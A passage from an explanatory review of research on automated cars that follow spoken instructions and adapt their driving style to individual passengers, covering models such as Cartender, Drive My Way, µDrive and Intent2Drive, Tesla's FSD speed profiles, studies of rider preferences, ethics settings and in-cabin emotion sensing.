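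They then tested several versions of the model on pairs of feasible instructions for the same recorded scene. In 200 pairs, the instructions required different manoeuvres. In another 96, they required the same manoeuvre in a different manner, such as braking gently or hard, or slowing down early or late. A version passed a pair only if it followed both instructions.

| Version | Both manoeuvres | Both manners | Driving quality | Scenes with a usable plan |
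|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language | 0% | 0% | 6.24 | 98.98% |
| Imitation, recorded drives only | 23.67% | 3.13% | 6.32 | 96.40% |
| Imitation, with added drives | 39.50% | 9.03% | 7.04 | 94.78% |
| The same, with g | 45.83% | 12.85% | 6.95 | 97.70% |
| *Full Cartender* | 57.00% | 35.07% | 7.10 | 97.70% |
| Cartender without g | 41.67% | 0% | 7.00 | 94.40% |
| Cartender without the reward | 50.00% | 4.51% | 6.37 | 97.70% |
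| Cartender, imitation and reward trained together | 57.00% | 5.21% | 6.94 | 97.70% |
| Cartender, different method of optimising the reward | 58.17% | 4.86% | 7.00 | 97.70% |

Comparing the second and third rows tests the one-outcome explanation most directly, because both versions used the same imitation procedure and training budget, but only one also learned from the added drives. The added drives raised success with opposite manoeuvres by almost 16 percentage points, but the model trained on them still failed at least one instruction in six out of ten pairs.

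Full Cartender carried out 73.83% of individual manoeuvre requests and fulfilled both requests in 57% of pairs, close to the roughly 54.5% expected if its failures were independent. A car that always did the same thing in a given scene would rarely complete a pair, so Full Cartender's remaining errors don't resemble those of such a car.

The manner score depended more on the training method. The full version of Cartender reached 35.07%, but this fell to about 5% when Chen and colleagues trained imitation and reward together, or optimised the same reward differently. The manoeuvre score barely changed in either case. Cartender was particularly weak on timing. In 32 pairs of instructions to slow down either early or late, it got the order right only 35.42% of the time. A passenger who asks it to brake earlier for the next junction might well notice no difference.

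The number g helped Cartender disregard impossible requests, but it also made the model follow fewer reasonable ones. With g, Cartender's average success at the two tasks was 64.8%, up from 54.1% when every instruction had its full effect. But weakening all instructions by the same amount gave 61.9%, so judging each scene added only about three points. All these tests used fixed recordings, and Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the model in traffic that reacts to it.

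### Amplifying the instruction

Hu and colleagues change how much influence the command has after training. During training they hide the command in 30% of examples, so the model learns to plan both with and without it. When driving, the model can then calculate

guided plan = plan without command + w × (plan with command − plan without command)

This formula has the same form as Cartender's, but Cartender uses a factor of at most 1 to weaken doubtful instructions, while Hu and colleagues use a factor of at least 1 to strengthen the command. For example, if the plan without a command ends in the middle of the lane and "change lane to the left" moves that endpoint one metre left, setting w = 3 moves it three metres, roughly into the next lane. Values of w above 5 led to abrupt steering and hard braking.

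Planning twice took up to 564 milliseconds per decision, compared with 295 for the baseline model, SimLingo. Hu and colleagues therefore developed a shortcut. For each command, they calculate in advance how the model's average internal state differs from the average over all commands, then add a tenth of that difference to the internal state while the model drives. This took 286 milliseconds per decision. On Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from SimLingo's 65.78% to 71.16%, and the driving score from 86.08 to 87.18.

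These gains show better driving along set routes, but Hu and colleagues didn't give the model opposite commands in the same scene. Guidance can't help a model that ignores its instructions completely, because the difference it amplifies would be zero. The shortcut also needs a separate average for each command. Hu and colleagues could calculate one for each of the six commands they used on Bench2Drive, but there is no average for a request like pulling in behind the flower stall.

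## Adapting the driving style to one person

A passenger who gets carsick wants gentle braking on every trip, and she shouldn't have to ask for it at each junction. Asking might not work well anyway, since Cartender was much worse at following requests about driving style than requests for specific manoeuvres. Carmakers usually handle lasting preferences with a few preset modes. Researchers are now trying to fit the driving to the individual, which raises the questions of whether people want a car that drives as they do and how far other road users should have to put up with their preferences.

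### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and manages speed while a driver watches the road. An earlier edition of its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes separate controls for choosing a driving profile (Chill, Standard or Hurry) and for setting the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit.

Tesla changed this in autumn 2025. It added a slower profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max, according to release notes reproduced in *Version 2025.32.8.20* on Tessie, a third-party site. The scroll button on the steering wheel, which had set an exact speed offset, now switched between profiles. In its current manual, Tesla describes the five profiles as follows:

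| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit | Not specified |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

Sloth is the only one of Tesla's FSD speed profiles whose description mentions the speed limit. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that Tesla made Sloth the default because new users are alarmed when the car speeds soon after they switch on FSD.

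The main weakness of these profiles is that one setting controls both speed and lane-changing. If each had five levels, a driver could choose among 25 combinations, but Tesla offers five. A driver who wants to stay within the speed limit but readily overtake slow lorries has no suitable profile. The profiles also change with software updates. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some owners complain that Standard is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the limit.

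A driver writing for Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, argues that because Tesla holds him responsible for the car's speed, it should "give me back the tool to set it". Tesla doesn't plan to. On 3 August 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "max speed control is an anti pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. Teslarati also quotes him as saying that Tesla is working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. However, Tesla's manual for the Dutch market still lists a speed offset that the driver sets.

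Mad Max attracted the most attention. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla tested a mode of that name in 2018 and withdrew it after an outcry. On 24 October 2025, Shepardson (2025) reported that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was asking Tesla about the new version after users wrote on social media that it could exceed posted speed limits. The agency added that the human driver is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

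NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation of FSD on 7 October, before it asked about Mad Max, so Jalopnik's headline has the order wrong. The investigation covers traffic violations in about 2.88 million vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), the agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. When NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions on 3 December 2025, it defined the suspected defect as running red lights, driving into opposing lanes, using the wrong lane and breaking the rules at railway crossings. It did not list speeding, which was the complaint about Mad Max. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 for part of its reply.

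Tesla's manual still lists the Mad Max profile, though the version of FSD that The Driven tried in Australia in June 2026 had only the other four. Speeding has also become an issue in driverless cars. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and reports no crashes. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) also reports on a study in which FSD exceeded speed limits and misidentified road signs.

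### Learning a style from thirty drivers

Presets also can't interpret a remark like "I'm late for work". Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Drive My Way* and propose a vision-language-action model that adapts both to a person's habits and to what they say at the time. They recruited 30 drivers with varied experience, who answered a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. Each then drove 20 routes in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The routes included overtaking, merging, junctions and pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars.

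The questionnaire is the user profile. One neural network converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers, and another converts a short stretch of the person's driving into an embedding of the same kind. Training brings the two embeddings closer together when they belong to the same driver and pushes them apart when they don't. For a stretch driven by person m, it minimises

loss = −log [ exp(sₘ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ) ]

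where sⱼ is the similarity between that stretch and driver j's questionnaire, the sum runs over all drivers, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates them. Suppose there are three drivers, τ is 0.5, and the similarities are 0.8 for the right driver and 0.3 and 0.1 for the others. The fraction in the brackets is then 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. If all three questionnaires matched equally well, the fraction would be a third and the loss 1.10.

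After this training, the car needs only the questionnaire, so it can adapt to someone whose driving it has never recorded. But two people who give the same answers get the same style. The model also learns from so few drivers that it could easily learn a coincidence as a rule, for example if the older drivers in the sample happened to be the cautious ones.

SimLingo does the driving, and Wang and colleagues add a component that makes small corrections to its speed and steering. They train this component by reinforcement learning. At a given moment the model tries four corrections, a reward function scores each one, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward ties the corrections to the driver's profile by measuring how closely the resulting action matches what that driver did.

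If each scene came with only one driver's profile and actions, a model could learn to ignore the profile, just as models learn to ignore instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore also pair each scene with the profile of the least similar driver, and rescale the recorded action to serve as that driver's target. Their printed formula seems to invert the scaling, which may be a misprint. If the recorded driver accelerates twice as hard on average as the other driver, the formula doubles the action instead of halving it.

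For instructions, the reward becomes

R = wₛ × safety + wₑ × efficiency + w꜀ × comfort

The safety score is 1 if the car, at its current speed, would take at least a minimum time to hit anything, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency score is highest at a preferred speed and falls as the car departs from it. The comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. For each instruction, GPT-5 proposes the weights on the three scores, the preferred speed and the limits, and experts review them. The instruction "I'm in a rush" raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency, and lowers the minimum time to a collision.

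This lets the model trade safety for other goals. In a version with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, a smooth action at the preferred speed that gets too close to another car scores 0.65, the same as a smooth action that keeps a safe gap but is far too slow. If an instruction puts more weight on efficiency than on safety, the model gets a higher reward for driving too close than for driving too slowly. The collision multipliers in NAVSIM and nuPlan rule out this trade.

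### Faster, slower and riskier

Wang and colleagues tested the model on Bench2Drive and ended each route at the first collision. The table gives results for aggressive and conservative instructions. Efficiency is the car's speed relative to nearby traffic.

| Model | Instruction | Driving score | Success rate | Efficiency | Mean speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 78.56 | 65.83% | 247.60 | 7.66 m/s | 25.35 s |
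| SimLingo | Conservative | 78.18 | 65.56% | 238.77 | 7.21 m/s | 33.02 s |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | Aggressive | 82.19 | 70.97% | 253.10 | 7.86 m/s | 19.69 s |
| Drive My Way, fixed weights | Conservative | 81.48 | 71.05% | 246.80 | 7.75 m/s | 22.51 s |
| *Drive My Way* | Aggressive | 79.50 | 67.36% | 281.56 | 7.72 m/s | 26.93 s |
| *Drive My Way* | Conservative | 82.72 | 71.56% | 237.06 | 6.18 m/s | 47.38 s |

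The full model's efficiency was 19% higher with aggressive instructions than with conservative ones, compared with 4% for SimLingo and under 3% with fixed weights. Adjusting the weights to the instruction clearly widens the range. But much of the wider range comes from slower driving. Drive My Way was hardly faster on average than SimLingo when told to be aggressive, but considerably slower when told to be conservative. With neutral instructions it averaged 6.34 m/s, almost the same as with conservative ones.

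Hurrying also lowered the car's success rate by about four points, which means it drove less safely or less reliably. The loss was larger in some situations, such as scenes that call for emergency braking, where the model scored 95.10 with one fast driver's profile and 84.02 when it also received an aggressive instruction.

The profiles also changed the car's average speed, which was 8.54 m/s (31 km/h) with Driver 1's profile and 5.57 m/s (20 km/h) with that of the cautious Driver 2. To test whether the model drove like each person, Wang and colleagues grouped the drivers by their recorded driving, then checked how often the model's drives fell into the right group. They did so 92% of the time for two drivers from the training data and 83% of the time (10 of 12 test routes) for two drivers outside it. An older method based on a preference for speed or comfort scored 25% to 58%. Ten evaluators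 also compared the model's drives with recordings of the same four drivers. Their average similarity ratings were 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, against 3.5 to 6.2 for the older method.

These are good results for unseen drivers, but two people are too few to show that a questionnaire usually predicts a driving style. The evaluators also judged whether the car drove like a particular person, but nobody asked that person whether they would like to ride in it.

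In a smaller study, five evaluators rated how well the driving matched a conservative, neutral or aggressive instruction. They all rated Drive My Way above SimLingo, but their scores also covered comfort and perceived safety, and seem to reflect their own tastes. Two of them rated conservative drives highest and aggressive drives lowest for all three models tested, in all four types of scene. Two others did the opposite, and the fifth always preferred neutral. This consistency would be hard to explain if the scores measured only how well the driving followed the instruction.

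The recorded styles may also not suit a real car. Even with the profile of Driver 2, who was cautious, Wang and colleagues report an average acceleration of 5.15 m/s², about what a car reaches in hard braking. The measurement may include simulator noise, and people may drive more roughly when they can't feel the car move.

### Preferences as rules and numbers

Like other end-to-end models, Drive My Way doesn't store following distance as a value that people can look up. Two other systems store a user's preferences in readable form. Both build on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner has parameters that engineers normally set once for everybody.

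*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) lets users write the rules themselves. A rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional event that ends it. One example, for a cautious user, is triggered when the car detects another vehicle, on the condition that it is night. The car then dips its headlights and lowers its maximum speed by 5 km/h until the other vehicle is gone. Users can also set the following distance, the room to leave around obstacles, or whether the car may borrow an adjacent lane.

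The carsick passenger could write a rule that always applies and limits acceleration and braking to 1.5 m/s². She would set the limit with the action long_acc_range, but she would also have to switch on check_traj, which makes the planner check its trajectories against such limits. Without check_traj, the rule would look right but have no effect. Rules can also conflict. If one rule has already set the maximum speed to 40 km/h, another that would set it to 30 doesn't take effect, even though it is more cautious. A command given during the drive overrides both.

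The µDrive team tested the system on ten simulated scenes in which Apollo tended to break Chinese traffic law, cause a crash or get stuck, and ran each scene 20 times. On its own, Apollo complied in at most 40% of runs. With suitable rules and commands, it complied in every run. Changes to speed and following distance took effect in about a tenth of a second, and lane changes in about a second. This shows that rules can control the planner, but the researchers wrote them knowing what had gone wrong in each scene. No ordinary user took part, so it's unclear whether riders could write good rules or would want to.

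Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*, spare the user this work. The user says what they want in ordinary words, and a language model classifies it as aggressive, normal or conservative, with the help of the three most similar examples from a collection of labelled commands. The software then loads a matching set of planning parameters. Apollo chooses the speed profile with the lowest total cost, which is

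J = wₛJₛ + wᵥJᵥ + wₐJₐ + wⱼJⱼ

The four terms measure how far the car is from its planned position, how far it is from its desired speed, how much it accelerates or brakes, and its jerk. A similar formula governs its sideways path. Bi and colleagues define three levels for each style. The table gives some of their values and the resulting lane changes on a simulated Austrian motorway.

| | Aggressive, level 1 | Aggressive, level 3 | Normal, level 1 | Conservative, level 1 | Conservative, level 3 |
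|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on desired speed (wᵥ) | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Weight on acceleration (wₐ) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight on jerk (wⱼ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Limit on acceleration and braking | 3.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 2.75 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| *Average time to change lanes* | 2.48 s | 3.72 s | 3.77 s | 5.17 s | 6.17 s |
| *Highest sideways acceleration* | 3.54 m/s² | 3.37 m/s² | 3.10 m/s² | 2.85 m/s² | 2.04 m/s² |

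If the passenger says "please go gently, I get carsick", the language model might classify this as conservative, level 1. The weight on jerk is then 3.0, compared with 0.2 for aggressive, level 1, and the weight on desired speed is 10 instead of 30. Relative to desired speed, jerk therefore has 45 times more weight. The car takes about twice as long to change lanes and pushes her sideways less.

Because the values are public, anyone can also spot a mistake. Bi and colleagues intended level 3 to be the strongest expression of each style, but the most aggressive lane changes came from level 1. Someone who turned the aggressive style up to level 3 would get a car that changes lanes almost like a normal one. This probably happened because they ranked the settings by distance from the average lane change across several measurements combined, and a setting can be far from average without being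 quicker.

The language models are the less reliable part of the system. With examples, seven fairly small models correctly classified an average of 97% of explicit commands, but only 82% of implicit ones, which hint at a wish without naming a style. Without examples, they classified 72% of the implicit commands correctly. Even a correct classification loses much of what the user said, since a carsick passenger and a nervous one would both get the label "conservative". Bi and colleagues have not yet asked drivers whether the resulting lane changes are what they wanted.

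### Whether people want a car that drives like them

Drive My Way counts it as a success when the car drives like its owner. Nine years earlier, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) had tested the assumption that people want this. Fifteen people drove in a simulator. In a later session they rode in a simulated autonomous car that drove in several styles, including their own, another participant's, a more aggressive one and a more defensive one. They weren't told which style was theirs.

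Participants generally preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively. Preferences also varied with the situation, so someone might like a brisk lane change but want the car to leave plenty of room behind the vehicle in front.

If this holds generally, a car that imitates its owner's recorded driving more closely is more likely to be too aggressive for them. Asking people how they think they drive might then be a better guide to what they would enjoy than recording them. A likely explanation is that drivers know when they are about to brake, but passengers don't. The study had few participants, however, and a simulator can't reproduce the forces that make a passenger carsick.

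A later simulator study suggests that whether people prefer a car that drives as they do also depends on age. In *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving*, Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) tested automated driving with younger and older people, in a familiar style based on their own and in an unfamiliar one. The younger people preferred the familiar style, while the older people preferred the unfamiliar one, which was usually faster than their own. The older people may have been driving slowly to compensate for slower reactions, which was unnecessary when the driving was automated.

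The two studies reach opposite conclusions about how people's wishes differ from their own driving, but both give reasons not to simply copy the driver. Tesla's plan to learn "implied preferences" could avoid this problem if it relies on what people do while the car is driving. A driver who presses the accelerator while FSD is on has shown that they want FSD to drive faster, regardless of how they drive themselves. But interventions can be ambiguous, since someone who brakes may want a slower car in general or may have seen a cyclist that the system missed. Inferring unstated wishes is difficult in other ways too, and this kind of evidence doesn't exist in a car without pedals.

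### Who should set the limits

Some preferences barely affect other people. If the car brakes gently for a carsick passenger, the driver behind will hardly notice. But a preference for speed can endanger others. Suppose two identical cars brake equally hard from the same point, one travelling at 50 km/h and the other at 60. When the faster car reaches the place where the slower one stops, it is still moving at √(60² − 50²), or about 33 km/h, which is fast enough to badly hurt a pedestrian standing there.

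Philosophers and lawyers first debated user settings in the context of unavoidable crashes. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose a control that lets passengers set how much weight the car gives their own lives compared with those of others, from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. They argue that somebody has to make this choice, and that if the manufacturer makes it for everyone, passengers lose a decision the law has so far left to the driver. With the knob, users would keep the choice and bear responsibility for it. The driver in Electrek also ties control to responsibility, arguing that he should control the car's speed because he already has the responsibility.

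Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, reply that people would be worse off if everyone could choose their own car's ethics setting. They expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had acted selfishly. A mandatory setting that minimises total harm would therefore benefit even the people who would have chosen a selfish one.

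The same logic can apply to driving styles. In this invented example, a driver who hurries gains 2 points from saved time, and the other driver loses 3 points from added risk. Each cell lists your result first, then the other driver's.

| | They drive calmly | They hurry |
|---|---|---|
| You drive calmly | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| You hurry | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Each driver gains 2 points by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up at −1 instead of 0. Both would do better under a rule that made both cars drive calmly.

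This argument holds only if the harm to others is larger than the gain to the user. If hurrying took only 1 point from the other driver, two hurried drivers would each end up at +1, and a rule against hurrying would make both worse off. The argument therefore supports strict limits on speed and following distance, but not on how softly a car brakes for a red light or where it sits within its lane. Caution can also burden others. One µDrive rule limits the car to 15 km/h for the last 100 metres before a junction. At that speed the stretch takes 24 seconds, compared with about 7 at 50 km/h, and everyone behind has to wait.

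A driving style also affects other people on every trip, while an ethical knob for crashes would matter only in very rare emergencies. This difference favours limits on style. Traffic law already sets many of those limits, so the practical dispute is mostly about whether a car should let its user break them, as human drivers often do. One argument for some freedom is that a car keeping to the speed limit on a motorway where everyone else is faster may be a nuisance and perhaps a hazard. Tesla's Standard profile follows the flow of traffic. But if every automated car matches the speed of the cars around it, the traffic as a whole will never slow down to the limit.

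Software can enforce a limit without taking away the user's other choices. In the Apollo planner that Bi and colleagues use, the speed limit and the space occupied by obstacles are strict constraints. The user's weights affect only which permitted trajectory the car picks, so even on the most aggressive setting the car can't exceed the speed limit. µDrive is more permissive, because its action comply_signs lets a user tell the car to disregard traffic signs. Its developers concede that this is dangerous in general but defend it as useful in emergencies.

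Another of µDrive's example rules raises the car's maximum speed by 10 km/h on motorways in good weather. The rule is meant for Madeira, where the developers say the law allows this, citing a Reddit post. The rule doesn't check the car's location, so it would also add 10 km/h on the mainland if the owner took the car there and forgot about the rule.

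## Inferring what a passenger needs without being told

A passenger in a car without pedals can't press the accelerator to show that she is in a hurry, and she may be too ill or too frightened to say what she needs. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan et al., 2026) argues that removing the driver also removes someone who noticed such needs and responded to them. Robotaxi companies have already run into this problem with sleeping riders, whom a taxi driver would have shaken awake. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports 99 emergency calls about such riders during Waymo's first nine months in Austin.

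Luo and colleagues built a system, Intent2Drive, that uses a passenger's words, behaviour and circumstances to try to work out what she needs, and then adjusts the drive. They compare this to theory of mind, the human ability to infer what other people want or believe from what they do.

### From a mother's words to a driving style

In one of their six worked examples, a mother is holding her one-month-old baby on the way to hospital after a family accident. She asks the car to drive as smoothly as possible because any bump might wake him, but she doesn't mention the hospital or the accident. Besides her request, the system receives her emotions (anxious, stressed and panicked) and her behaviour, such as sitting rigidly, tapping her fingers and watching the traffic. It is also given her age range, occupation, anxiety disorder, low trust in autonomous vehicles and strong dislike of risk, along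 with a short description of the situation, called the scenario.

A language model reads all this and writes down the passenger's "latent state", which has five parts:

m = (g, u, c, p, ρ)

Here g is her goal (to reach the hospital because of the accident), u her urgency (high), c her condition (anxious), p her preference (comfort) and ρ her tolerance of risk (low). The same model then writes a two-part objective for the planner:

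z = (o, d)

The destination o comes from the goal, and the driving style d from the other four parts. The style must be "aggressive", "standard" or "conservative". The mother's objective is "hospital, conservative".

The model learned from examples, without a fixed formula, to turn high urgency and low risk tolerance into "conservative". The six published cases suggest what it learned.

| Passenger | Urgency | Condition | Preference | Risk tolerance | Driving style |
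|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother with a baby, going to hospital | High | Anxious | Comfort | Low | Conservative |
| Manager with motion sickness | High | Unwell | Comfort | Low | Conservative |
| Housekeeper going home from work | Low | Exhausted, in pain | Balanced | Medium | Standard |
| Volunteer on the way to a bird survey | Low | Calm | Balanced | Medium | Standard |
| Executive catching a flight | High | Stressed | Efficiency | Medium | Aggressive |
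| Mother collecting a child from school | High | Anxious | Efficiency | Medium | Aggressive |

The two mothers are equally hurried and anxious, but one asked for a gentle ride and the other begged the car to hurry because her child was waiting alone as it got dark. In all six cases, the preference alone is enough to predict the driving style, and most of these passengers had more or less stated their preference. The housekeeper's case is a better argument for looking beyond what passengers say. She asked for a smooth, safe drive, much as the first mother did, but her record leads to the "standard" style.

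A more serious flaw in the mother's objective is that it omits her hurry. A taxi driver would probably take the quickest route to the hospital and drive it gently. Intent2Drive's planner receives only a destination and a style, so it gets the same objective for her as for a passenger who likes comfort and has a routine appointment at the same hospital. The volunteer asked for the most eco-friendly route and for the car to watch out for wildlife, but neither request reaches the planner, which receives only "coastal wetland reserve, standard". A choice among three styles is as coarse as a choice among left, right and straight, and it cannot express an unstated need such as space at the kerb to unload a suitcase.

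### What the accuracy figures measure

To train the model, Luo and colleagues collected questionnaires and interviews from 226 adults between April and June 2026. The participants described trips and what they would want from the car, which gave 1,120 usable records, about five per person. GPT-4o then wrote a variant of each record, keeping the scenario but changing one to three details about the passenger so that a different driving style would suit. This is a sensible precaution against the model relying only on the scenario. The researchers kept 240 of the real records for testing and trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on most of the rest.

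The trained model named the right destination for 81.25% of the test records (195 of 240) and the right driving style for 85.42% (205). Before training, it scored 37.50% and 60.83%. Three larger general-purpose models scored at most 67.08% on destinations and 69.58% on styles. However, this comparison partly measures whether a model knows the expected labels. One of the three, Qwen 3.7, got urgency right in only 2 of 240 records, far worse than guessing among low, medium and high, so it was presumably using labels that the scoring did not accept.

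Across 240 records, the version that worked out the passenger's state first got five more destinations and ten more styles right than a version that went straight from the record to the objective. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, so gains this small could be chance.

The destination score is probably too high because of how Luo and colleagues divided the data. They put all 1,120 GPT-4o variants in the training and validation sets, including the variants of the 240 test records. As a result, the model had trained on a near-copy of about nine in ten test records, with the same scenario and, presumably, usually the same destination. Their check for exact duplicates would not catch these near-copies. The effect on the driving-style results is harder to guess because each variant had a different style from its original.

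A robotaxi passenger normally enters her destination in an app, and a car that guessed instead would get 45 of these 240 trips wrong. Inference is useful mainly when plans change during the ride. For example, the manager with motion sickness wished aloud that the car would slow down or stop, and the objective changed to reaching a safe place at the roadside.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much each kind of evidence contributed by adding one kind at a time. The objective score is the average of the destination and style scores.

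| Evidence available to the model | Passenger's state | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's words | 46.53% | 51.25% |
| + personal attributes | 50.35% | 53.96% |
| + emotional and physical state | 61.32% | 57.50% |
| + behaviour, such as posture and gaze | 62.15% | 58.54% |
| + any emergency, such as severe nausea | 63.13% | 58.96% |
| + the scenario, which describes the situation | 81.29% | 83.34% |

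The score rose from 51.25% with words alone to 83.34% with the full record, but this is limited support for going beyond commands because parts of the record state the answer. The scenario accounts for 24 of the 32 points gained, and in the mother's case it includes the fact that she "urgently needs to reach the hospital". Copying the destination from that sentence is reading comprehension, and a real car would have no such sentence. Other fields also contain answers. The executive's comfort state is "willing to sacrifice comfort for speed", and the sick manager's record includes the judgement that comfort matters more to her than punctuality.

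The smaller gains depend on the order in which the inputs were added. Behaviour added only one point to the objective score, but the model already had the passenger's emotions as input, and tapping fingers add little to a record that includes the word "anxious". Behaviour might have contributed more if it had come straight after the passenger's words. If the scenario had come second, everything after it might have added very little.

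The labels also vary in quality. GPT-4o extracted the five-part states from the participants' records and judged whether the model's free-text answers matched them. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure agreement with proxy labels rather than with anyone's state of mind. The driving-style labels are more reliable because participants chose the styles and reviewers then confirmed or corrected them. Most participants were imagining the ride, though, since only 31 of the 226 had been in an autonomous vehicle.

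### A competent drive for a passenger who isn't there

Luo and colleagues then connected the model to a route and trajectory planner and tested the combined system in nuPlan, whose closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules. On one standard set of scenes, the system scored 93.02 when the other road users repeated their recorded movements, almost as high as the recorded human drivers' 93.53. When the other road users could react, it scored 84.05, while a rule-based planner scored 92.12.

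These scores show that the car still drives competently, but they don't measure whether it served its passenger. nuPlan's recordings don't include passengers' needs, so the researchers matched each scene by hand with a record from their own dataset, and the scoring formula doesn't use that record. If they had swapped the executive's record for the sick manager's and the car had driven exactly as before, the score would have been the same. They also don't compare the planner with a version that received no passenger information, which would at least have shown how much the adjustment lowered the scores.

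The only evidence that the car drives differently for different people is a demonstration in one traffic scene. With the destination fixed, the "aggressive" car overtakes earlier, and the "conservative" one leaves a larger gap and moves more smoothly. The planner can therefore respond to the style it receives, whereas many of the models in Language2Drive failed to respond to instructions in words. Nobody rode in the car or watched the drives to judge whether they suited the passenger, and Luo and colleagues want studies with real passengers before any claims about deployment.

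### What sensors pick up in a cabin

Intent2Drive takes the word "anxious" as input. A car would have to infer that the passenger is anxious from a camera, a microphone or a wearable sensor, and research on this kind of inference suggests that the car would often be wrong.

In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a simulator on a moving platform. The simulated car took a bend and braked for a stop sign, either calmly or briskly, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt. When the car drove briskly, the pedestrian doubled their loss of comfort.

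Their faces showed almost none of this. Of the 24 people whose expressions the software could analyse, 15 had no detectable reaction to the critical moment. Eight of the other nine had expressions the software classified as happy, and fear was never the dominant emotion. People may smile when something startles them or turns out to be harmless, so a car that relied on this classification would wrongly register the hard braking as something those eight passengers enjoyed.

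Skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, was more useful. A neural network that combined it with the vehicle's motion predicted the reported discomfort well. But as van Elburg and colleagues point out, skin conductance responds in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental effort. A car might therefore detect that a passenger was uneasy without being able to determine whether to slow down, stop or leave her to concentrate on her work.

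Accuracy figures for emotion recognition can be much higher when the emotions are performed. *InCarEmo* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the carmaker SERES, identified six emotions with 82.25% accuracy from video, voice and text. Its 25 participants acted out scripted conversations in parked cars after performance training, and the researchers re-recorded clips in which the emotion didn't match the label. The result is therefore a poor guide to passengers who sit through a near miss with a blank face. Voice alone reached 73.80% and the transcribed words alone only 41.69%, which matters for Intent2Drive because a written record of what a passenger said omits much of what her voice would reveal. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026) describes the same bias towards strong emotional signals in existing datasets, and recorded people's subtler responses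 when a simulated autonomous car behaved unexpectedly.

The best evidence from real traffic comes from Karlsruhe. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, ran eight studies with 144 participants, most of whom rode in an automated car or shuttle with a safety operator on board. They dropped two kinds of sensor because a consumer headband for measuring brain activity produced inconsistent data, and heartbeat showed no significant relationship with how people felt or what the car did. They kept cameras, voice recordings and a breathing belt, which worked well enough.

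In the final study, 32 passengers rode through a city at up to 50 km/h, wearing the belt and rating their feelings on a tablet. Schneider and colleagues mapped the ten moments when each person breathed fastest. Most clusters were at junctions. One was on a faster stretch, where six passengers' breathing peaked at the point where the car changed lanes unusually close to the kerb. Clusters in the passengers' ratings tended to follow shortly after the breathing clusters, which suggests that both were responses to the same events.

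This method is a promising way to find places where a car upsets people in general, but it is much less suited to inferring how one passenger feels during one ride. Every passenger has ten fastest moments of breathing, even on an uneventful ride, and 26 of the 32 passengers had none of theirs at that lane change. In an earlier study, some clusters matched no visible event, and the researchers suspected that passengers had been talking to the safety operator. The studies also only measured passengers, and the car never changed its driving in response.

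### Cameras, consent and false alarms

To notice the rare passenger who falls ill, a car must monitor every passenger. In *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares this to a taxi driver's mirror, though a mirror keeps no recording. In the same article, Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private", and the economist Alessandro Acquisti doubts that passengers are fully informed about how companies will use the data.

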